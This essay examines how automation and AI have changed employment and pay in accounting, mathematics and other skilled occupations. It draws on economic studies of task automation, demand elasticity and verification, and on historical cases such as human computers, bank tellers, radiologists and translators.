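Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024) studied the following decade in *Technological Investment and Accounting*. They used a Census survey that has recorded college majors since 2009, and took the 662,815 respondents up to 2019 who had a business degree. Of these, 23% had majored in accounting, 9% in finance and the rest in subjects such as marketing. They matched each person's industry to official figures for its software spending in the year of the survey.

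Friedman and his co-authors compared how employment of accounting, finance and other business graduates changed when an industry spent more on software. They allowed for the number of accounting graduates each industry usually employs and for whatever affected all business graduates in a given year. When an industry raised its software spending by 11%, the typical yearly increase, it employed 0.8% more accounting graduates, 1.7% more graduates in other business subjects and 2.4% more finance graduates. Accounting employment therefore rose with software spending, but by less than employment in the other fields. The gap was clearest for ready-made software and was too small to distinguish from chance for custom-built programs.

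Pay moved in a similar way. With 11% more spending on ready-made software, finance graduates earned about 0.6% more, while accounting graduates' pay barely changed. Friedman and colleagues describe accounting pay as "weakly" declining, but the change is indistinguishable from zero in their main estimates. The evidence for a relative loss is much stronger. Among graduates in the same industry and year, an 11% rise in software spending went with a fall of about half a percent in accounting pay relative to finance pay.

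Accountants' wages lagged, which suggests that accounting jobs grew slowly because employers needed accountants less. If too few people had wanted the jobs, employers should have had to pay more.

The scarcity of accountants that led firms to adopt QuickBooks could still explain part of the employment result. An industry that couldn't find accountants would employ fewer of them and buy more software, so the software would appear to have reduced employment. But the shortage would also raise accountants' pay in the industries that bought the most software, and no such rise appears in the data. If scarcity was at work, software's true effect on accountants' pay may have been worse than the estimates suggest.

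Software also affected accounting graduates unequally. For the oldest quarter, an 11% rise in spending on ready-made software was associated with about 0.8% lower pay. Graduates with a minor in computing, mathematics or engineering earned about 1.5% more. Only 2% of accounting majors had such a minor, though, and people who study computing alongside accounting probably differ in other ways too. The study also tracks people by degree, not occupation, so an accounting graduate who became a management consultant still counts.

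### Why fewer students chose accounting

In 1990, 22% of American business graduates had majored in accounting and 10% in finance. By 2021 the figures were 14% and 16%, and finance was ahead for the first time. Over the last twelve of those years, finance graduates' lead in median pay grew from about $5,000 to $17,000.

Friedman and his co-authors think students noticed the pay gap. They compared states and found that where accounting pay had fallen further behind finance pay, fewer 20-year-olds chose accounting over finance in later years. The link was strongest after three years, when a 10% wider gap was associated with about 5% fewer accounting majors relative to finance majors. But pay differences explained only about 3% of the variation between states and years, so students' choices also depended on a great deal else.

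Professional bodies and the press have instead mostly blamed the 150-hour rule for putting students off. It requires certified public accountants to have 150 semester hours of college coursework, 30 more than an ordinary four-year degree. This explanation is plausible, because the rule adds a year of study for no extra starting salary, but it fits the pay data less well. A rule that kept people out should have made accountants scarcer and better paid. All but six states had also adopted the rule by 2009, and the pay pattern held when Friedman and his co-authors compared only people in the same state and year, who faced the same licensing rules. Still, an unchanged rule can become a stronger deterrent if finance graduates can earn $17,000 more without the extra year.

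Low starting pay is another common complaint. The study separates low earners, who are often beginners, from people in the middle of the range. In choosing what to study, students responded about five times as strongly to the gap in median pay as to the gap among the lowest earners. They seem to consider what the career pays over time, so a better first salary alone might not bring many of them back.

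The appeal of other majors is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because software contributed to it. Most of the pay gap opened because software raised pay in finance rather than cutting it in accounting. People with finance degrees seem to have kept finding ways to sell what software let them do. Accounting can therefore lose students without shrinking, if the same technology benefits a neighbouring profession more.

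Recent figures show a partial recovery. Accounting salaries rose by 12% in 2022 and 9% in 2023 while the supply of accountants stayed flat, according to FM magazine's *Accounting talent*. Prices were also rising quickly, but raises that large suggest a shortage of accountants more than weak demand. Undergraduate enrollment in accounting reached 267,278 in the autumn of 2024, nearly 29,000 more than a year earlier, according to the careers publisher Vault. The timing roughly fits the salary increases if students take two or three years to respond to pay. However, graduate enrollment fell by 2.8% in the same year, and the large firms PwC, KPMG, RSM and Grant Thornton were announcing job cuts. The study of software spending ends in 2019, so it can't explain the rebound, and one good year doesn't show that the earlier decline is over.

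### What accountants do with generative AI

Generative AI can now do some of the work that earlier accounting programs left to people. Choi and Xie's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* describes a program that classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals, which are costs and income that belong to a month even though the money hasn't moved yet. Ordinary ledger software needs someone to decide which account a payment belongs to, whereas this program suggests one with a confidence level.

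Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants for *Human + AI in Accounting*. They also worked with the maker of an AI accounting program to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They moved about 8.5% of their working time, or nearly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. The trade publication CFO Dive reported that firms also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

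Choi and Xie conclude that AI augments accountants rather than replacing them, but their numbers are also consistent with job losses. If each accountant can serve 55% more clients, six or seven can serve the clients that ten served before. The others keep their jobs only if firms find new clients or existing clients want much more work done. The study measures what happened to accountants who had work, so it cannot show how many accountants firms will hire.

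The 55% is also an uncertain measure of AI's effect. Nearly all the accountants surveyed already used the partner company's software, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Energetic accountants with many clients may simply have taken up AI first. The transaction data are better in this respect because firms installed the program at different times, so Choi and Xie could compare early users with later ones. But their registered study period ran only from November 2024 to March 2025. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and accountants' habits have had time to change.

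The most worrying finding, according to Stanford's business school, is that junior accountants were more likely than senior ones to accept the program's answers even when it had flagged them as uncertain, and gained less from it as a result. Senior accountants stepped in when the program's confidence dropped. Of the accountants surveyed, 62% were concerned about errors. Juniors have traditionally learned to spot a wrong entry by making thousands of entries themselves, and seniors can supervise the program today because they learned the job before it existed. MIT Sloan, the business school where Xie works, asks how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

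### The official forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of accountants and clerks to keep diverging. Its projection for accountants covers 2024 to 2034, and its projection for clerks, published in August 2026, covers 2025 to 2035.

| | Accountants and auditors | Accounting clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,579,800 (2024) | 1,532,400 (2025) |
| Projected change over ten years | +72,800 (+5%) | −85,600 (−6%) |
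| Median pay, May 2025 | $83,680 | $50,670 |

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects about 144,100 openings a year for clerks, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. It expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising, as people have expected of accountants since VisiCalc. The bureau expects AI and other technologies to automate routine accounting work, but does not expect this to reduce overall demand for accountants.

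In 2022 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for accountants would grow 6% over the ten years from 2021, to a little over 1.5 million, and the actual number passed that within three years. But the Bureau makes its projections by extending past relationships into the future, and it assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. If progress is much faster, it warns, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". It has no data on how AI will change productivity in each industry, so it adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. Its forecast of 72,800 more accountants therefore assumes that AI will be about as disruptive as earlier software.

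The number of accountants and their pay have held up less well in the era of QuickBooks and its successors than they did in the spreadsheet's first twenty years. AI has only begun to take over small professional judgments, such as deciding which account a payment belongs to. Mathematicians who take comfort from accounting are relying mainly on the earlier period, when software did the clerks' work, whereas AI provers have started with work that mathematicians do themselves.

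## When does automation shrink a profession, and when does it enlarge it?

Over the same decades of software use, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell while the number of accountants rose. Economists explain such differences by the tasks that make up each job. Roughly, a profession grows when people buy much more of its output as the price falls, provided people still have to do part of the work. Demand can fail to rise enough, and machines can take over the remaining work, sometimes suddenly.

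### A job as a bundle of tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided job tasks into routine ones, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine ones. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) recounts how computers changed the demand for workers according to how much of each kind their jobs contained. Similar later work explained why computers could affect people with similar schooling so differently.

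Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe opposing effects of automation. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. But the output also gets cheaper, so people buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks that still need a person. New tasks can also appear. The spreadsheet had all of these effects on the work of Allen Sneider, the Boston accountant. It took over his re-adding, made budgets cheaper and gave him the "what-if" work.

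In this framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can raise or lower it. Using industry-level data for the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They inferred the new tasks from industry totals, so the split is approximate. Still, it is evidence against the idea that new tasks always appear when old ones are automated.

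### How much more do people have to buy?

The effect of cheaper output is easy to work out in a simple case. Let one unit of output, say a client's yearly budget, take one hour of human work. A machine then takes over a share s of that hour and costs nothing, so each unit needs 1 − s hours. Let the price fall in line with the human hours, and let e be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Where people used to buy one unit, they now buy (1 − s)^(−e). Multiplying the hours per unit by the number of units gives

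human hours = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

Suppose a machine does three quarters of the work, so the price falls to a quarter of what it was. Each unit then takes a quarter of the human time it did before. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, people buy twice as much and human hours halve. If e is 1, they buy four times as much and the hours stay the same. If e is 1.5, they buy eight times as much and the hours double.

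| Share of the work taken by the machine | Human hours, e = 0.5 | Human hours, e = 1 | Human hours, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula breaks down in the last row. When e is above 1, it implies that people buy an unlimited amount at a price of zero, which is impossible. However much they buy, each unit needs no human time, so total human hours are zero. In the right-hand column, the profession's hours therefore rise to ten times their original level, then fall to zero when the machine takes over the final one percent.

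James Bessen reaches the same threshold in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019). Employment equals the output people want divided by the output each worker produces. If productivity rises by one percent and the price falls by one percent, employment changes by e − 1 percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand, so it grows only when e is above 1. Bessen restricts this to technology that makes workers more productive. Where machines replace people entirely, he notes, demand for the product no longer affects employment, because no workers are needed to make it.

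### When people have enough

A product's elasticity can change over time. Bessen estimated it for three American industries near the start of mass production and again about a century or more later.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls the estimates very rough, but the fall is very large in every case. During the 19th century, cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive while consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because the population grew larger and richer, so the industry needed over three times as much labour. American mills making woven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

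His explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth is expensive they buy a set of clothes, and when it gets cheaper they buy curtains too. Suppose a product has a hundred possible uses, and the highest price people would pay for each is spread evenly from zero to the cost of ten hours' work. If a unit takes nine hours to make, people buy it for ten uses, and the industry needs 90 hours of work. At five hours a unit, they buy it for fifty uses and the industry needs 250 hours. At one hour, they buy it for ninety uses and the industry needs only 90 hours again. Automation lowers the price throughout, but past the midpoint too few uses remain for new sales to make up for the labor saved on each unit.

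A profession that grew through one round of automation may shrink in the next, even if the technology has the same kind of effect. Bessen limits his forecasts to ten or twenty years for this reason. Demand for financial calculation may have been at an early stage in 1979 and closer to saturation when growth in accounting slowed after 2002, although students switching to finance could also explain some of the slowdown.

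### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The formula assumes that the machine's share of the work is free, and its results are sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that running the machine costs 15% of the old price. With three quarters of the work automated, the price now falls to 40% of its old level instead of 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, people buy just under four times as much as before instead of eight times, so human hours come to 99% of their old level instead of doubling.

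Prices may also not fall when costs do. Bessen assumes competitive markets, in which rivals force a firm to pass its savings on. A firm without rivals can keep the savings, and then customers don't buy more. Firms can also automate in ways that do little to cut costs. *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026) reports on research by Acemoglu and a colleague, which found that American firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned a wage premium, rather than where it would have raised productivity most. This displaces workers with little of the fall in price that could compensate by raising demand. Research mathematics often has no price at all, which is a problem for any argument that automation will increase demand by lowering prices.

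The formula assumes that a unit of output is the same product before and after automation. Sneider's clients came to buy advice on decisions, which is arguably a different product. Ignoring such a change can make the forecast too pessimistic, because an elasticity measured on the old product misses uses that nobody had thought of. Bessen similarly argues that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently failed to foresee major new applications.

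Finally, the formula counts hours of work as if anybody could do them. It doesn't cover pay or who would be qualified for the hours that remain.

### Which tasks go

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT add expertise to the model by assuming that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines haven't taken over. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task qualify. If a machine removes the easy tasks, the remaining tasks are harder on average. Fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls relative to other jobs. If a machine removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, pay falls and employment rises. The same task can be expert in one job and routine in another.

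Computers automated many of the tasks of accounting clerks and of inventory clerks, who count and record a firm's stock. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping tasks and were left with more problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more specialized tasks, such as working out prices, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
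| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39%, but average real pay across all workers rose by roughly a quarter over the same years, so the clerks gained about a tenth relative to everybody else. A typical clerk of 1980 didn't necessarily get a 39% raise, because the average would also rise if the least qualified clerks left. Autor and Thompson think both raises and departures played a part across the occupations they studied, but they can't separate the two with any confidence from their data. Software can also take the expert work out of a clerk's job, as in the fall in skill that Cooper and Taylor found in Glasgow's job advertisements.

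To test the idea on 303 American occupations without relying on their own opinion of each job, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions. Specialists coin terms for things that outsiders rarely discuss, so an expert word is rare and turns up mostly in one subject. "Pernicious" is rare but could appear anywhere, unlike "elasticity", which suggests that the subject is economics. They took each word's score from a guide based on 60,000 samples of texts that American students read, and averaged the scores over each task and then over each job.

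The measure gives some odd results, such as rating dental assistants as more expert than computer scientists. Among managers and executives, better-paid jobs tend to score lower, apparently because official descriptions of executive work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". But the measure does predict pay. A job one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 18% more in 1980 and about 36% more in 2018, and much of the link remains after accounting for education.

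Next they compared government descriptions of each job from 1977 and 2018. Because the wording had changed, they used a language model to compare the task descriptions by meaning. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data on computers. About two thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with a sixth of those added.

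Changes in expertise and in the number of tasks had separate effects. With the number of tasks held constant, if an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. With expertise held constant, if an occupation gained 10% more tasks, its pay rose by about 3% and its employment by 14%. Occupations varied widely around these averages, and changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth.

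Those comparisons don't show what caused what, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all its routine tasks after 1977. Relative pay rose in jobs predicted to gain expertise and fell by a similar amount in jobs predicted to lose it. The evidence on employment is much weaker. They detected no effect in the full sample, and found one only after dropping four occupations whose employment had collapsed (telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators and operators of certain textile machines). They also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because every task in those jobs was routine, leaving nothing to measure.

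They dropped the four because their model assumes that every job contains some tasks that machines cannot do, and these jobs probably didn't. The finding therefore applies only to occupations that kept some work for people, and it can't be used to predict whether a given profession will be one of them.

Autor and Thompson also assume that demand is elastic, so in their model the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people could do the harder job. They acknowledge in a footnote that clerks might instead have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Under the first explanation, further training would have led to a job for a clerk in 1985, but under the second there would already have been too many trained clerks.

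Accountants are a puzzle for the theory because their numbers grew after the spreadsheet took their easiest work. New tasks and growing demand must have outweighed any narrowing of entry to the profession. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) extend the argument to AI and stress that it matters which tasks machines take, not only how many. If provers take the expert part of mathematics and leave work that more people can do, the closer precedent is inventory clerks, whose jobs grew in number but paid less.

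### The last human task

In recent history, automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service or because another technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen expected AI to follow this pattern because it still failed badly at many tasks in 2019, but that reason is weaker now.

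A profession may not be safe from automation just because it has survived so far. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses a simple probability model in which a job disappears only once machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are a random draw from them, the chance that the job is fully automated is β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that chance is about 0.1% when machines can do 50% of all tasks, 35% when they can do 90%, and 90% when they can do 99%. In reality, a job's tasks tend to be similar, so a machine that can do one can often do the others, and whole jobs would disappear earlier than in this model.

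Until every step of a job is automated, the person who remains can become more valuable. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work in the others, whereas automating all of them lowers it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a single job. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One bad step can ruin the whole product, so the model multiplies the qualities of the steps together.

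For example, suppose a job has four tasks and an eight-hour day, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A worker who does everything spends two hours on each task and produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 2, the worker has four hours for each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the machine's quality were only 1, output would still be 16. If machines do three tasks at quality 2, the worker spends all eight hours on the last one and output is again 64. If a machine of quality 2 then takes over the last task, output drops back to 16. To replace the worker without reducing output, that machine would need a quality of 8, four times the worker's quality on each task before automation.

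Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, which is a reason to stay calm while AI takes over parts of a job. But the last task left to a worker is both the hardest to give up and the one a firm gains most from automating. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author imagine that automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm pays the $10 million and still pays the salary. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the salary. A reader of Imas's post concluded that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

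Economists disagree about how far firms will automate. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a firm compares the full cost of a person doing a task with the full cost of an AI system, including the expected cost of mistakes, and switches abruptly to the AI once it is cheaper. Development costs are spread over every use, so a $10 million system adds $10,000 to each of a thousand uses but only $10 to each of a million. The model treats the task as fixed and leaves out new tasks, wages and demand, so it can predict when a task will be automated but not how many jobs will remain.

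Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, expect that firms will often automate only part of a task. They treat a task as a set of decisions that must reach a required accuracy. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to let the AI do what it does well and pay a person for the rest, even when full automation is possible. For computer vision, they estimate that individual firms could profitably automate tasks that account for only about 11% of the pay for exposed work. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy, because the users split the cost. This matters for AI provers because they run on general-purpose models that AI companies have already paid to develop, so a mathematics department doesn't have to pay for the last gains in accuracy itself.

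The order of the work also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps. A step is more likely to go to AI if the one beside it already has, and jobs use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered among human ones. Presumably each handover between person and machine adds work. A person working between two runs of machine steps is therefore less secure than one at the end of the chain, since automating their step would join the two runs.

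Over a long enough period, the protection may run out everywhere. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn each task from data that accumulate through production. The economy approaches full automation regardless of how much data it starts with or how unequally tasks benefit from data. This result describes the long-run limit and requires data on every task to grow without bound. Judgments that people rarely make or never record could remain unautomated for a very long time.

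### Checking what the machine has done

Checking the machine's work may be the last task left to humans. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying it can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. Work that is cheap to automate is safe to hand over if checking it is affordable. If checking is too expensive, firms will be tempted to use the work unchecked, which is dangerous.

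Checking a machine's output can preserve expert work or reduce it, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the machine takes three quarters of the work, but a person needs another quarter of an hour to check each unit. Human time per unit is then half an hour instead of a quarter, and the price is twice what it would be without checking. At an elasticity of 0.5, total hours are 0.71 times their original level instead of 0.5, so checking preserves work. At 1.5, they are 1.41 times that level instead of 2, because the higher price puts buyers off. Where demand is elastic, quicker checking therefore gives experts more work, as long as checking time never reaches zero.

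If the machine does everything except the checking, even a few minutes of human checking per unit are enough to avoid the bottom row of the table, so a great deal depends on whether a person has to do the checking. Catalini and his co-authors warn against using AI to check AI, because both may share the same blind spots and produce false confidence. Lean avoids this problem by checking formal proofs with fixed rules, and it takes no human time. In mathematics, then, people would have to be needed for something other than checking that the steps are correct.

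Automation may also reduce the supply of people able to check its work. In the model of Catalini et al., automating junior work shrinks the next generation of experts, who would have learned by doing it, just when their judgment is most in demand. Senior people who write down what they know also supply the data used to train their replacements. These are theoretical predictions, not measurements, though they fit Choi and Xie's finding that junior accountants trusted their software too readily.

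Firms can also move the boundaries between jobs, which Autor and Thompson's model holds fixed. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that wages follow the most expert task in a job, and that a senior job can survive automation with its tasks still together while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears. The senior person then checks the machine's work instead of a junior's, and the firm has no obvious reason to hire a potential successor.

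## What happened to other skilled occupations when machines took over part of the work?

Whether a profession survives automation depends on how much more of its work people buy when it gets cheaper, and on whether machines can take over the last human task. Nobody knows either in advance, so it helps to look at occupations where the outcome is at least partly known. Optimists cite bank tellers and radiologists, and pessimists cite translators. Both tend to leave out human computers, the people who did calculations by hand, whose occupation was once the closest to mathematics.

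### Human computers

Until about 1945 a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced enormous tables of logarithms by dividing the work among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group of skilled calculators turned them into instructions, and several dozen people with little schooling added and subtracted. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005) follows the trade as far as the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. At its largest the project employed about 450 people, most of whom did simple arithmetic on worksheets that mathematicians had designed.

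Other human computers were highly trained. The Langley laboratory in Virginia, which did aeronautical research for the US government, hired its first five women computers in 1935 and hundreds more over the next decade or so. Many had mathematics degrees and had taught in schools. They read measurements off wind-tunnel film, worked them through formulas and plotted the results, which engineers had previously done themselves.

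During the Second World War, nearly 200 women worked as human computers at the University of Pennsylvania, calculating the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second flight. ENIAC, the electronic machine that the university finished in 1945, took 30 seconds. The Langley aeronautical laboratory brought in electronic computers during the 1950s, and by about 1970 the job of human computer had disappeared.

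People have bought far more calculation since then because its price has fallen so much. The added demand did not preserve the jobs of human computers, because machines did every step of the new arithmetic too.

Some of the human computers took jobs that the machines had created. The Army chose six of the Pennsylvania women to program ENIAC, and one of them, Betty Holberton, later helped develop the programming language COBOL. Margot Lee Shetterly tells the Langley story in *Hidden Figures* (2016). Dorothy Vaughan, who ran the laboratory's segregated pool of Black women computers, learned FORTRAN and taught it to her staff. Mary Jackson became an engineer. Katherine Johnson worked on spaceflight, and in 1962 the astronaut John Glenn asked that she check by hand the machine's calculations for his orbit.

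These are the careers that historians had reason to write about, so they probably make the transition look easier than it was. No official series seems to have counted human computers, and nobody followed a whole pool of them to find out how many became programmers, went back to teaching or stopped working. Those with mathematics degrees had the best chance of making the transition. A worker on the Tables Project who had only done additions had learned nothing there that a programmer needed.

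### Calculation inside mathematics

Mathematicians had always done a lot of calculation themselves. The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent ten years working out a formula for the position of the Moon and ten more checking it, and the result filled two volumes in the 1860s. In 1970 three researchers at Boeing's laboratories in Seattle repeated the work on a computer in about 20 hours and found three errors.

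Programs for this kind of work soon reached ordinary mathematicians. MIT began developing Macsyma, an early computer algebra system, in the late 1960s. Cleve Moler wrote the first MATLAB in the 1970s so that his students could do matrix calculations without writing FORTRAN, and Mathematica followed in 1988. These programs took over some expert work, such as finding formulas for difficult integrals, which used to require experience, ingenuity and a book of printed tables. In 1969 Robert Risch published a procedure that decides whether an integral has a formula of the usual kind and, if it does, finds it. Computer algebra systems now use parts of that procedure, although universities still teach students to integrate by hand.

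Mathematicians kept doing research, but they changed the order in which they worked. Computers let them work through thousands of examples before deciding what to try to prove. Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer did this around 1960 on an early computer at Cambridge. They counted the solutions to equations called elliptic curves in many small number systems, and saw a pattern that linked each equation's counts to its number of ordinary solutions. Their conjecture became one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 1992 a group of mathematicians founded the journal *Experimental Mathematics* for work of this sort.

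Mathematicians also had to check the machines' work. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a number theorist in Virginia, was adding up a series involving prime numbers when he got inconsistent results. After months of ruling out his own mistakes, he traced the problem to a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip.

American universities awarded roughly 700 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year in the mid-1980s, before most mathematicians had computer algebra programs on their desks, and about 2,000 by the late 2010s. But the mid-1980s were a low point, and the figure had been well over 1,000 in the early 1970s. US doctorates in all subjects also grew by about three quarters between the mid-1980s and the late 2010s. Much of the growth in mathematics and statistics must have come from the general expansion of universities and from demand for statisticians. Nothing suggests that computer algebra reduced the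 number of mathematicians, but there is little reason to think it increased the number.

The software harmed human computers but spared mathematicians because human computers were paid to calculate, while mathematicians were paid for theorems and teaching. For mathematicians, calculation was only part of the work of producing a theorem. Computer algebra is therefore a good precedent for AI provers only to the extent that a proof, too, is a step toward what mathematicians are paid for, and for the past century proofs have been close to what they are paid for.

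### Bank tellers

Bessen made the bank teller a favourite example of optimists about automation. American banks installed their first cash machines around 1970, and between 1995 and 2010 the number of machines rose from about 100,000 to 400,000. They took over the teller's most common tasks, paying out and taking in cash. Tellers didn't disappear, according to Bessen's *Learning by Doing* (2015), because branches became cheaper to run. An urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, so banks competed for customers by opening more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling accounts and loans and getting to know customers.

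By Bessen's figures, every 100 branches with 20 tellers each became 143 branches with 13 each, which would have cut the number of tellers by about 7%, from 2,000 to 1,859. Autor puts the national total at about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, so some of the increase must have come from outside the branches or years that Bessen's figures cover. Total US employment grew by about 40% over the same three decades, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a fifth.

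Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, but also because the law changed. Many states had restricted how many branches a bank could have, or where. They relaxed these rules during the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Nobody knows how many of the new branches would have opened without cash machines.

Teller employment has since fallen by roughly 40%, from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau expected a further fall of about 15% over the following decade. The number of bank branches peaked around 2009. The financial crisis started the decline, but smartphones probably did more to sustain it, because customers who can deposit a cheque by photographing it have less reason to visit a branch.

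Cash machines took over some of the teller's tasks but left the branches in place. Banking by phone made branches less necessary, so tellers also lost the selling and advising work that had protected their jobs. Someone studying tellers in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that automation was harmless to them. The median teller earned about $39,000 in 2024, a fifth less than the median American worker, so the move towards advising customers didn't make the job well paid.

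### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, and thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, radiology is short of people. In 2025, American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Average pay was around $520,000, the second highest of any medical specialty. Deena Mousa, who collected these figures for the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that pay had risen by 48% since 2015. Prices rose by about 35% over those years, so pay rose only about 10% in real terms. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that has built or adopted hundreds of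 AI models, had over 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant the reading of images, and he thought he had been wrong about timing but not direction. AI has indeed matched or beaten radiologists on many narrow image-reading tasks. But Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest talking to other doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching.

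The best evidence on labour comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned half the women to this routine. For the other half, AI scored each image, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Screening programmes invite a fixed group of women, so reducing the reading work doesn't lead to much extra screening. The trial therefore points to radiologists spending fewer hours reading mammograms, although most of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, and many American clinics never had one.

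AI has also helped radiologists write their reports. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, radiologists who worked from AI drafts finished them about 15% faster on average, across roughly 24,000 reports.

Experts do not always perform better with a machine's help. Nikhil Agarwal of MIT and his colleagues gave 180 radiologists X-ray cases with and without an AI system's predictions. The system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Hospitals might sometimes get better results by letting either the system or a radiologist handle a case alone. If they reach that conclusion, the argument that AI only assists experts becomes weaker.

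Law and insurance also protect radiologists. In the United States, a doctor must normally sign the report, and insurers pay for a doctor's reading. An ageing population also needs more scans. Hinton's forecast failed partly because regulators, insurers and hospitals moved slowly, so radiology is weaker evidence about occupations in which the law doesn't require a professional's signature. Journals require an author's name on a proof, but no law requires a licensed professional to check it.

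### Translators

Google launched its free translation service in 2006 and made it much better in 2016 by switching to neural networks. The number of translators and interpreters in the United States still grew, from about 58,000 in 2010 to about 78,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau had projected 42% growth from 2010 to 2020, and it now projects about 2% over a decade.

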